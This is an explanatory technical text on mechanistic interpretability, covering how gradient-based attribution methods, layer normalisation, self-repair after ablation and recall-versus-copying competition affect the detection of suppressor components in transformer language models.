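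*RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient in the attribution patching formula with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score backwards through the network by fixed local rules. It takes the same amount of computation as attribution patching. On the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large on IOI, its scores correlated at 0.956 with exact patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching.

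A correlation between signed scores would reveal a reversed sign on a large component, but it can miss one on a weak component. If ten components have effects of +10 and the method reports an eleventh component's effect of −0.5 as +0.5, the correlation stays above 0.99. A high correlation on one model and task therefore doesn't establish that the method gets the sign of modest suppressors right.

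The rules also determine what the method can detect. Any rule that treats a gate as a constant would give A in the gated example an effect of +0.12. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) raise a similar objection to an earlier relevance method, which treats attention weights as constants and so discards information about why a head attends where it does.

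### Modified gradients in GIM

Edin and colleagues' own method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the backward pass in three ways. One is to hold the normalisation divisor constant.

Another is to halve the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, including the gate and signal in a gated MLP. If *Q* = 4*X* and *K* = 5*X*, then *QK* is 180 at *X* = 3. Setting *X* to zero removes all 180, but the gradient estimate is 360 because it adds the effects of removing each factor separately. Halving gives exactly 180. In the gated example, halving changes the estimate from −0.72 to −0.36, which has the right sign but is further from the exact value of −0.64.

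Suppose a head gives two positions a weight of 0.5 each and copies the same content from both. Lowering either score moves attention to the other position and leaves the output unchanged, so both gradients are zero, even though lowering both scores would change the output. GIM's third change is to recompute the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which flattens the weights. At temperature 2, a gap of 8 between two scores acts like a gap of 4, and the softmax's slope rises from 0.00034 to 0.018.

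Flattening the softmax can also reverse the gradient's sign. Suppose a head's weights on three positions are 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01, and the positions add 1, 0 and 5 to a logit per unit of attention. The gradient for the score of the most attended position is +0.053. At temperature 2 the weights become 0.69, 0.23 and 0.07, and the gradient becomes −0.043. But blocking attention to that position would lower the head's contribution from 0.94 to 0.45, so the position supports the token. The flattened gradient has the wrong sign because flattening raises the third position's weight from 0.01 to 0.07.

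On a benchmark of circuit-finding methods, GIM averaged 2.13 on a score that preserves the sign of each connection's estimate, against 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP. GIM and EAP-IG performed about equally on a second score, which uses absolute values. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may be better at telling positive from negative contributions, which would explain why it outperformed EAP-IG only on the first score.

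This result is indirect evidence about whether GIM gives components the correct sign. The signed score rewards circuits that perform well, so a method can score highly by leaving suppressors out, as ACDC did when it used the logit difference. The result does not show how often GIM gives an individual suppressor a negative score.

### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang correct the straight line by adding a term for its curvature:

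*f*(*a′*) − *f*(*a*) ≈ *δ* · ∂*f*/∂*a* + ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ*

where *δ* is *a′* − *a* and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives. One additional backward pass gives the new term without computing the whole matrix. In the gated example, the correction at A = 0 changes the estimated effect from +0.46 to −0.60, close to the exact −0.64. At A = 1 it overshoots, from −0.72 to −1.58. Zhang and Wang therefore also offer a version that divides the patch into several smaller steps.

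They measured the error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, one head at a time | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual prompts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
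| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual prompts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too costly | 71.4 |

The gains are large on IOI, except in Pythia-410M, where the one-step correction more than doubles the error. On factual prompts, even the best method leaves an error of at least 40%. A reversed sign adds to this error but can't be distinguished from a large error in magnitude, and the measure ignores every head outside the top five.

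GIM did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks in this comparison, but had a lower error in a smaller test on Pythia-410M (2.6% against 4.4%). Zhang and Wang explain that GIM aims to find faithful circuits of connections, not to estimate the effects of individual patches. Its scores should not be read as predictions of a single ablation's effect.

Zhang and Wang also calculate a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. When the score is near 1, adding the second-order term as a correction could change the size of the estimate substantially or reverse its sign. The score for the saturated attention weight is 8, which clearly indicates that the first-order estimate is unreliable, but the one-step correction only moves the estimate from −0.005 to −0.05. In GPT-2 small, head L4H11, which feeds the keys of later heads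 in the IOI circuit, ranked 7th by exact effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong. The second-order term itself can show whether a sign is likely to flip, but the score can't because it is an absolute value. Ignoring higher-order terms, the sign flips only if the second-order term has the opposite sign to the first-order estimate and is larger in magnitude.

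Zhang and Wang attributed most of the error to the network after the patched component, while Kramár and colleagues traced many missed components to the softmax that immediately follows a query or key. These results are compatible because Zhang and Wang patched the outputs of heads, which come after that softmax. They tested individual MLP neurons only in models with GELU. In Qwen, which has gated MLPs, they tested the output of whole MLP layers, so their results don't show how well the correction handles a single gated unit.

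To test the signs directly, one could patch a sample of components exactly and report how often the estimate has the right sign, separately for promoters and suppressors. The sample should include components with estimates near zero, since these may well include components that close a gate or saturate a head's attention.

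## Suppression through layer normalisation

Normalisation divides the residual stream by a scale that depends on the whole vector before each layer reads it. A component can therefore weaken the influence of every other component by making the vector longer, even if its output does not oppose theirs. Direct logit attribution and attribution graphs both hold the scale at its observed value, so neither detects this kind of suppression.

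### How a longer vector lowers a score

GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Llama and many other current models use RMSNorm, which leaves out the mean subtraction and the learned bias. It divides by the root mean square of the entries, which is the vector's length divided by a constant.

Suppose the stream is (3, 0), a token's output vector is (1, 0), and normalisation only divides the stream by its length. The token's score is 3/3 = 1. The table shows what happens when a component adds a vector to this stream.

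| Component adds | Stream | Length | Score | Direct logit attribution | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 0) | 3 | 1 | | |
| (0, 4) | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 |
| (1, 4) | (4, 4) | 5.66 | 0.71 | +0.18 | −0.29 |

The vector (0, 4) is orthogonal to the token's output vector, so direct logit attribution gives the component zero, although removing it would raise the score from 0.6 to 1. The vector (1, 4) points slightly towards the token, so direct logit attribution gives it a positive contribution. But the component lengthens the stream so much that it lowers the score.

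The effect also depends on what the stream already contains. If the stream is (3, 4), a component that adds (0, −4) shortens it and raises the score from 0.6 back to 1.

The same write can have different effects under LayerNorm and RMSNorm. Suppose the residual stream is (3, −3), and two tokens' scores are the first and second entries after normalisation. Both methods divide by 3, so the scores differ by 2. Adding (4, 4) to the stream gives (7, 1). LayerNorm subtracts the mean of 4, which recovers (3, −3) and leaves the scores unchanged. RMSNorm divides by 5, and the difference falls to 1.2. Adding a constant to every entry can therefore suppress score differences in Llama, which uses RMSNorm, but not in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm.

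### The size of the error

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how far direct logit attribution is from the exact direct effect. They computed the exact effect by subtracting each attention head's output from the final stream of GPT-2 small, recomputing the scale, and recording the change in the correct token's logit. Over 1,000 passages, the average error was 49% of the average size of the exact effect (95% confidence interval 30–66%).

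They then fine-tuned the model while replacing its divisors with constants, one normalisation step at a time. The resulting model's error was zero, as it must be when the output step is linear. Fine-tuning alone did not reduce the error, which was 58% in a control model that kept its normalisation.

These figures describe the error in the logit of one token. A change of scale also moves the average logit, which doesn't affect the probabilities, so the error in a logit difference could be larger or smaller. The measure excludes signs, so it doesn't show how often direct logit attribution misclassifies a suppressor as a promoter.

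Gradient estimates can also miss the scale's effect. In the example with (0, 4), the gradient taken with the component present gives an effect of −0.38, close to the exact −0.4. At (3, 0), where the component is absent, a small step in the second direction hardly changes the length, so the estimated effect is zero.

Researchers had suspected that normalisation caused many of the errors in attribution patching. But when Baroni and colleagues compared attribution patching with exact patching on 480 IOI prompts, removing normalisation did not improve the estimates. This suggests that the errors come from other nonlinearities, such as the softmax in attention. However, they patched the whole residual stream at each position, so the result may not apply to single components that act mainly through the normalisation scale.

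### Entropy neurons

Some neurons seem to specialise in changing the scale. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* identifies neurons in the last MLP layer that have large output weights but almost no effect on the relative scores of tokens. Training usually penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them probably does something useful. These are called entropy neurons because they affect how spread out the model's predictions are.

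GPT-2 small's output matrix converts the 768-dimensional residual stream vector into scores, called logits, for 50,257 tokens. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives 768 perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly it affects the logits. For about a dozen directions, this value is close to zero. The study found that the entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions, so they change the vector's length with little direct effect on any logit.

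To test whether they act through the scale, the researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its mean and measured the change in the model's loss twice:

1. With the scale free, they recomputed the final divisor after the replacement. The change in loss is the neuron's total effect.
2. With the scale frozen, they kept the divisor at its original value. The change that remains is the neuron's direct effect.

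The share of the effect that passes through the scale is then

share = 1 − (effect with the scale frozen) / (effect with the scale free)

If the loss changes by 0.10 with the scale free and by 0.02 with it frozen, 80% of the effect goes through the scale. For entropy neurons, this share was about 80% in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. Both loss changes are averages of absolute values, so the share doesn't indicate whether a neuron makes the model more or less confident.

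The study therefore also measured entropy on repeated text, where a model can become very confident by copying. The researchers joined two copies of the same 100 tokens and, during the second copy, limited each neuron to its average activation from the first. Limiting neuron 2378 in GPT-2 small's last layer reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, so this neuron normally makes the model much less confident during the second copy. On naturally occurring repeats of six tokens, the reduction was up to 20%. Limiting two of the other entropy neurons raised the entropy slightly.

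On ordinary web text, neuron 2378 slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. This is the same kind of hedging that Wang and colleagues proposed for the Negative Name Mover Heads, but the neuron doesn't need to select a particular token to suppress.

Attention heads that continue repeated text, known as induction heads, help to activate this neuron. Forcing one of them, L5H1, to attend only to the first token reduced the neuron's average activation during repeats from about 9 to about 4. Replacing the head's output with its average over repeated text reduced it only to about 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond mostly to repetition, whatever the next token is.

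Removing normalisation provides a separate check. Baroni and colleagues found that ablating the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 medium raised the original model's loss but had no effect in the version without normalisation. That version was also more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86, although the researchers think the disabled neurons are only part of the reason. Fine-tuning had already weakened the neurons in the control model but had not disabled them.

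### Growth of the residual stream

Normalisation also lets a model reduce the influence of old information without writing its negative. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that the norm of the residual stream in GPT-2 XL grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, which makes it about 4.9 times as large. A vector that an early layer wrote and no later layer reinforced is then only about a fifth as large after normalisation.

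Their favoured explanation is that drowning out old information is easier than cancelling it. To cancel a vector, a component has to write its exact negative, but it receives only the normalised version. If the vector has length 10 and the divisor is 5 on one prompt and 8 on another, the component reads a length of 2 on the first and 1.25 on the second. Writing back −5 times what it reads would then remove the whole vector on the first prompt but only 62.5% on the second. A component can write new information at a larger size without access to the divisor.

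The growth comes at least partly from the weights. The OV matrices grow across layers at roughly the same rate as the attention outputs, and random inputs of a fixed size produce increasingly large MLP outputs in layers 30 to 43. But the residual stream shrinks in some EleutherAI models, and Heimersheim and Turner suggest that a model could delete information if it can predict its own layer-norm divisor. The heads that Janiak and colleagues studied in GELU-4L cancel most of an earlier head's output, so models can also erase information explicitly.

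The stream can grow longer without old information losing influence. If a layer added a copy of the existing stream scaled to exactly 4.5%, normalisation would undo the change. A layer writing perpendicular to the stream would need a vector about 30% as long as the stream to produce the same growth. Heimersheim and Turner found that the layers' outputs were far too small to explain the growth unless they pointed partly along the existing stream. Some of the growth must therefore reinforce what is already there, and the figure of one fifth applies only to information that isn't reinforced.

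Ameisen and colleagues found the same growth in their 18-layer research model. They point out that a model has to keep amplifying information that later layers need. A feature's influence can therefore fade over several layers even when no other feature has a negative edge to anything the first feature affects.

### Missing divisors in attribution graphs

An attribution graph with frozen normalisation divisors can get the size of an effect wrong. Suppose an intervention adds a vector that is perpendicular to the residual stream and equally long. The stream becomes √2 times as long, so later layers receive the added vector at 71% of the size the graph predicts. They also receive everything else in the stream at 71% of its previous size, which can weaken features that have no edge from the changed feature.

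Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is why an intervention's effects differed more in size than in direction between the original model and the corrected one that underlies their graphs. They froze the attention patterns in both models, so changes in attention can't be the cause, but the transcoder still could be. Freezing the divisors in the original model as well would help to separate these explanations. If the sizes then agreed, the divisors would be responsible.

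### General damping and opposition to one token

A component that increases the norm of the residual stream reduces the differences between all logits by the same factor, whereas copy suppression lowers the logits of particular tokens. Measuring only one token's logit can't distinguish these effects. In the table below, both components lower token A's logit from 5 to 3, but the component that opposes A leaves the layer normalisation divisor unchanged.

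| | No suppressor | General damping | Opposition to token A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Logit of B | 3 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Logit of C | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| A minus B | 2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| B minus C | 2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Effect on A, scale free | | −2 | −2 |
| Effect on A, scale frozen | | 0 | −2 |

Repeating the ablation with the layer normalisation scale frozen distinguishes damping from opposition to A, because freezing the scale removes the effect of damping but not the opposition. The other logits provide a second check, since damping preserves the ranking of the tokens. In Llama 2 7B, ablating entropy neurons changed the entropy of the predictions considerably but rarely changed the top token.

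The sign of a damping component's effect on the logit difference depends on which answer already has the higher logit. If Mary's logit exceeds John's by 2, damping by a factor of 0.6 reduces the difference to 1.2. If John's logit exceeds Mary's by 2, the same damping changes the difference from −2 to −1.2, and the component seems to support Mary. Averaging over a set of prompts can therefore make a damping component look like a suppressor or a promoter of the correct answer, depending on how often the model is right.

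A frozen-scale test alone doesn't prove that a component opposes a specific token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* also describes token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to its log frequency. One of them, in Pythia-410M, suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This also makes the model less confident, but the neuron writes to the logits directly, so much of its effect would survive freezing the scale. To measure how much of the neurons' effect depends on token frequency, the researchers ablated them while holding the logits constant along the token-frequency direction. A claim that a component opposes one token therefore needs both a frozen-scale test and a check of its effect on the rest of the vocabulary.

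Damping can also look targeted when it happens before a hidden layer. Suppose two features each have a threshold of 2 and receive inputs of 3 and 10 from the normalised stream. If another component increases the stream's norm so that both inputs fall to 60%, they become 1.8 and 6. Only the first feature switches off, as though the component had inhibited it alone. To test this, one can freeze only the divisor applied to these features' inputs, holding it at its value without the component. If the first feature switches back on, the component was acting through the scale; otherwise, it is writing against that feature's input direction or acting through intermediate components.

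## Self-repair after ablation

When a researcher removes a component, later components receive a different input, and their response often makes up for part of the loss. This self-repair can make a component's total effect much smaller than its direct effect.

Suppose a head adds 3 to a token's logit, and a later suppressor subtracts half of whatever the head added.

| | Both present | Head removed | Suppressor removed |
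|---|---|---|---|
| Head's write | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Suppressor's write | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |

Removing the head lowers the output by 1.5, although the head's direct effect is 3, because the suppressor no longer has the head's contribution to subtract from. No other component replaces the head's contribution.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. In the suppressor example, ablation removes a direct effect of 3 but lowers the logit by only 1.5, so self-repair is −1.5 − (−3) = 1.5. A backup component that writes nothing while the head is present and 1.5 after it is ablated would give the same value, because the logit would fall from 3 to 1.5. The intact run distinguishes the two cases, since the suppressor's write is negative there and the backup's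 is zero.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found self-repair in the IOI circuit. When they knocked out the Name Mover Heads, other heads that do not normally copy Mary's name to the output began to do so. They identified eight of these and called them Backup Name Mover Heads. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three Name Mover Heads changes the logit difference by only 0.28 from 2.57. They also report that removing the Name Mover Heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added together.

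McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model completing factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the leading token, while the remaining attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

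Late MLP layers contributed to the repair in another way. In the intact model they lower the logit of the top token, and they lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that token was removed. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The MLPs' share of the response grew with the depth of the removed attention layer, and they accounted for almost all of it at layer 23 of 32.

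Nobody has established why training produces self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, but the Chinchilla model was trained without it. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it also signals that it is done. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the Name Mover Heads normally read, the backups copied names too. But they saw no sign of repair for some basic kinds of head, such as induction heads.

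### What the negative heads respond to

The two negative heads in GPT-2 small, L10H7 and L11H10, suppress names that earlier heads predict, so they should have nothing to suppress when the Name Mover Heads stop predicting Mary. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the input that the negative heads receive from the Name Mover Heads with its value from a prompt with three unrelated names. On average, attention to Mary then exceeded attention to the first John by only 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10.

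A negative head that attends equally to both names lowers both logits by a similar amount, so it no longer lowers Mary's logit relative to the other name's. The test doesn't show that the heads stop attending to Mary altogether, because two equally high attention weights would also give a difference of zero.

McDougall and colleagues also removed the three Name Mover Heads and recorded how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference rose. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total rise. Backup heads, which respond in the opposite way, were another source:

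| | When a Name Mover Head predicts a name | When the Name Mover Heads are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Negative heads | Attend to the name more and lower its logit | Attend to it less and lower its logit less |
| Backup heads | Attend to the name less | Attend to it more and raise its logit |

So the Name Mover Heads inhibit the backup heads by gating, but it is less clear which part of their signal does this. Deleting the direction of Mary's output vector from that signal made little difference to most backup heads, so they must respond to something else in it.

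*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that copy suppression in Pythia-410M fell almost to zero and the net backup response grew as the researchers removed ten retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the text. The researchers also deleted the retrieval heads' direct contribution from the inputs of selected later heads, leaving everything else in place. The copy-suppressing heads responded, but the backup heads did not. The backup heads therefore seem to depend on some other change that full removal causes.

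### Repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair outside these narrow tasks by replacing single heads' outputs on up to a million tokens of ordinary text. Many late heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models were partly repaired. Some of this came from the final normalisation, because removing a head usually shortens the residual stream and so enlarges what remains. If *S* is the normalisation scale before the ablation and *S′* the scale after it, then for a head with nothing after it except that normalisation

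change in logit = (*S*/*S′* − 1) · logit + (*S*/*S′*) · change in direct effect

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the scale ratio is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the 2% change in scale offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 lost.

On the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, the scale made up for around 30% of that effect on average. This figure is rough. Rushing and Nanda limited each token's share to between 0 and 100%, because tokens with small direct effects otherwise produced extreme values. In places they also describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

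They gave no overall share for neurons, since small changes in the set-up could alter it, but they found that a few neurons in the last MLP layer often did much of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the top repairing neuron made up for at least 10% of head L30H8's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. In most of the models, the top repairing neurons wrote against the correct token in the intact run and did so less after the ablation, like the suppressor in the first example. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the layer also changed slightly, in directions that largely cancelled out.

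Different neurons perform the repair on different prompts. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. The amount of repair for the same head also varied widely, from close to zero on some tokens to more than the head's original effect on others. An average over prompts may therefore describe few individual prompts well.

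### Suppressors that were active all along

An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it can't show whether a later component switched on or had been responding in proportion to the intervention's strength all along. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied that strength instead. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as the models judged whether statements were true or false, pairing each statement with one that differed only in the fact asserted.

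In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a dose λ, where 1 is their normal activation, −1 their activation on the partner statement, and 0 the midpoint. Within that range, the contribution of a later neuron or other direction was close to a straight line:

contribution = own + γ · λ

"Own" is what the later component contributes at the midpoint, and the slope γ is how strongly it responds to the dose. If the head in the first example writes 3λ, the suppressor writes −1.5λ, so its own term is 0 and its slope is −1.5. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of each direction's range.

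Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight and conclude that apparent self-repair is the release of opposition that was already there. But a negative slope alone doesn't establish this, because a silent backup can have one too. For example, a component with an own term of 1.5 and a slope of −1.5 contributes nothing at a dose of 1 and 1.5 at a dose of 0. Existing opposition also requires a negative contribution in the intact model. Some of their components have one, including a neuron in Qwen2.5-7B whose contribution started at −5.7 and reached +8.7 as the dose moved away from normal.

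They selected directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so negative slopes may be less common among components in general. In their data, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they audited. Rushing and Nanda's figure is 30%, but the two figures measure different things on different tasks.

To find the silent backups, Gong and colleagues measured the size of each head's ablation effect with and without the Name Mover Heads, then ranked heads by how much the effect grew when the Name Mover Heads were removed. This ranking separated the eight known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score was about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed.

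This ranking misses released suppressors. In the first example, removing the head shrinks the size of the suppressor's effect from 1.5 to 0, which puts the suppressor at the bottom of the list. A search for suppressors could start from the bottom, but a promoter that depends on the removed head would appear there too.

Later components also oppose earlier ones in ordinary runs of newer models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the outputs of neighbouring layers in seven model families. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes wrote in the missing direction instead.

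A cosine of −0.2 means that the opposing part accounts for only 4% of the squared length of the next layer's output. That part may also reflect erasure rather than opposition to a prediction. The pattern was absent in GPT-2 and Phi, so GPT-2 is not a reliable model for studying how neighbouring layers interact in these newer families.

### Hidden suppressors and false ones

Self-repair can hide a real suppressor. Suppose the head adds 3 to a logit and two suppressors follow, each subtracting half of what reaches it. The first subtracts 1.5 and the second 0.75, leaving a logit of 0.75. If the first is ablated, the second subtracts 1.5 and the logit is 1.5. The first suppressor therefore has a direct effect of −1.5 but a total effect of only −0.75. If the second suppressor always brought the logit down to 0.75, the first one's total effect would be zero.

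In GPT-2 small, the negative head L10H7 weakens a prediction before another negative head, L11H10, reads it, so ablating L10H7 leaves L11H10 with more to suppress. McDougall and colleagues found that the route through L11H10 accounts for up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the model's loss. Ablating both heads together would better measure how much they suppress.

Self-repair can also make a promoter look like a suppressor. If a head adds 1 to a logit and removing it causes a backup component to add 1.5, the logit rises by 0.5. The head's total effect is therefore −0.5, although its direct effect is +1. Rushing and Nanda saw repair exceed the head's original effect on individual tokens. They also found that setting a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M to zero could raise the correct token's logit even when the head's direct effect was positive. Only the final normalisation comes after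 that head, so the change in the normalisation's scale must have caused the rise.

The negative total effect still correctly measures what removing the head does. If the head's output normally keeps the backup inactive, the head does inhibit the backup. But its direct effect of +1 shows that it doesn't oppose the token. The difference between the total and direct effects is the later components' response, which can be traced to individual heads and MLP layers.

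Self-repair can also change how many components appear to matter. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues needed to edit fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect once they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. This fits their suggestion that later heads compensate for the edited ones, though they left a fuller test to future work. If later heads do compensate, then an unchanged output after intervening on a few heads is weak evidence that those heads are unimportant.

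## Facts from training against statements in the prompt

If a user writes "The capital of Poland is London" and then asks for the capital, a language model can recall Warsaw from training or copy London from the prompt. Researchers often describe this as a competition between two mechanisms, which suggests that recall and copying suppress each other.

Recall of a fact from training and copying from the prompt can favor different answers without either inhibiting the other. If recall adds 10 to the logit of "Warsaw" and copying adds 12 to the logit of "London", the model answers "London" because its logit is higher. Inhibition requires one mechanism to lower the logit of the other's answer directly or to weaken the other mechanism upstream. Suppose copying reduced recall's contribution from 10 to 6. Removing the copying heads would then raise the logit of "Warsaw" from 6 to 10, but if the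 mechanisms were independent, it would stay at 10.

### Memory heads and in-context heads

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, combined 248 countries with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts like "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They counted how often each of the two cities appeared in the model's answer. They tested GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

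Pythia gave the memorised capital more often for countries that occur more often in the Pile, the public text collection it was trained on. A frequent false capital in the prompt, such as Beijing, was less likely to displace the memorised one than a rare one such as Palikir. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, and this preference appeared first for the most frequent countries.

To find the heads responsible, Yu and colleagues applied direct logit attribution to all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B, using the logit difference between the two cities. They gave the name "memory head" to L15H7, which favoured the memorised city, and "in-context head" to a head in layer 19 that favoured the other city. They then multiplied each head's output by a constant that they had tuned on 200 examples.

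Without intervention, the model gave the in-context answer 26% of the time and the memorised one 43% of the time. Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 raised in-context answers to 86.2%, cut memorised answers to 4%, and removed the effect of country frequency. Strengthening the memory head raised memorised answers only to 50%. Strengthening the in-context head also had a smaller effect, and it barely helped when the false capital was frequent.

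Multiplying the head's output by −0.7 reverses it, so the experiment shows that this head can control the answer but overstates how much the head normally contributes.

It also doesn't show that the memory head suppresses "London" in the intact model, since the logit difference doesn't reveal which of the two logits the head changes. The head's weights suggest that it raises the logit for "Warsaw". When Yu and colleagues converted the main directions in its OV circuit into tokens, many of the tokens were geographical. The same scaling failed on CounterFact, a dataset of facts from many fields, where it reduced both kinds of answer and produced more invalid ones. L15H7 therefore seems to promote place names rather than memorized facts in general.

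### Writing against the false answer

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, built prompts from CounterFact with the pattern "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They used 10,000 prompts each for GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. GPT-2 small scored the false answer higher than the true one on 96% of its prompts.

They then applied the logit lens at each layer and position. In early layers, the true answer was strongest at the subject ("iPhone"), where the first MLP layer raised its logit from 0.9 to 1.93 in the second sentence. The false answer was strongest at the position where the prompt states it. At the last position, both logits rose steadily to about 15 by the final layer, and the false answer's logit became the larger of the two after the fifth layer. Attention layers contributed more to this gap than MLP layers.

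Three of the four heads that most favoured the false answer, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, are the Name Mover Heads from the IOI task. The two that most favoured the true answer, L10H7 and L11H10, are the Negative Name Mover Heads from the same task. Together, these two made up about 70% of all the negative contributions to the false answer's lead.

These two heads attend mainly to "Google" and lower its logit by 1.13 and 1.05, more than any other head does. They don't promote "Apple", and their contribution to this true answer is below average for their layers. So GPT-2 small does directly suppress the copied answer, but through a third process that acts on the result of copying and is separate from both the recall and copying mechanisms.

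To test the heads, Ortu and colleagues multiplied each head's attention weight from the last position to the false answer. They did this after the softmax, so the other weights stayed the same. Multiplying by 5 raised the share of true answers in GPT-2 small from 4% to 50%. In Pythia 6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%.

This intervention makes any weight above 0.2 larger than 1, which a softmax can never produce. If nearly all of the two heads' writes come from that position, they lower the false answer by about 11 instead of about 2. Removing the heads is a better test of their normal role. It reduced true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, so at ordinary strength they decide the answer on about 3.5% of the prompts.

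### Three reproductions

Three groups published reproductions of this work in 2025. In the first, *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues repeated the experiments on GPT-2 and added softmax-normalised logits as a second metric. They confirmed that the two answers separate mostly in later layers, through a small set of attention heads. When they simultaneously strengthened several heads that favour the true answer, the effect was larger than the separate changes would suggest. Weakening the copying heads as well increased it further.

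Ortu and colleagues had meant to keep only facts that the model completes correctly when the prompt contains no false statement. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 small met this condition, compared with 9,137 for Pythia 6.9B. After rebuilding the datasets, they still obtained the main results on both models, although in Pythia the subject position did not hold the true answer as it did in GPT-2.

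Dotsinski and colleagues then extended the work to a newer model, different prompts and different subject areas. In Llama 3.1 8B, one head clearly favoured the false answer, while support for the true answer was spread over many heads. Switching off that head or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true answer raised true answers only from 15% to 22%. The specialised heads may not exist in this model, or projecting onto the output tokens may fail to find them. About half of each answer's final logit appeared only in the last layer, which they could not explain.

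The second extension changed the opening word of the prompt or replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". The table shows how often GPT-2 small gave the true answer, among prompts where it gave either the true or the false answer.

| Prompt | Unmodified model | Attention to the false answer multiplied by 5 in L10H7 and L11H10 |
|---|---|---|
| "Redefine" | 5.0% | 46.2% |
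| "Review" | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| "Fact Check" | 3.4% | 32.1% |
| "Validate" | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| "Redefine", followed by a question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

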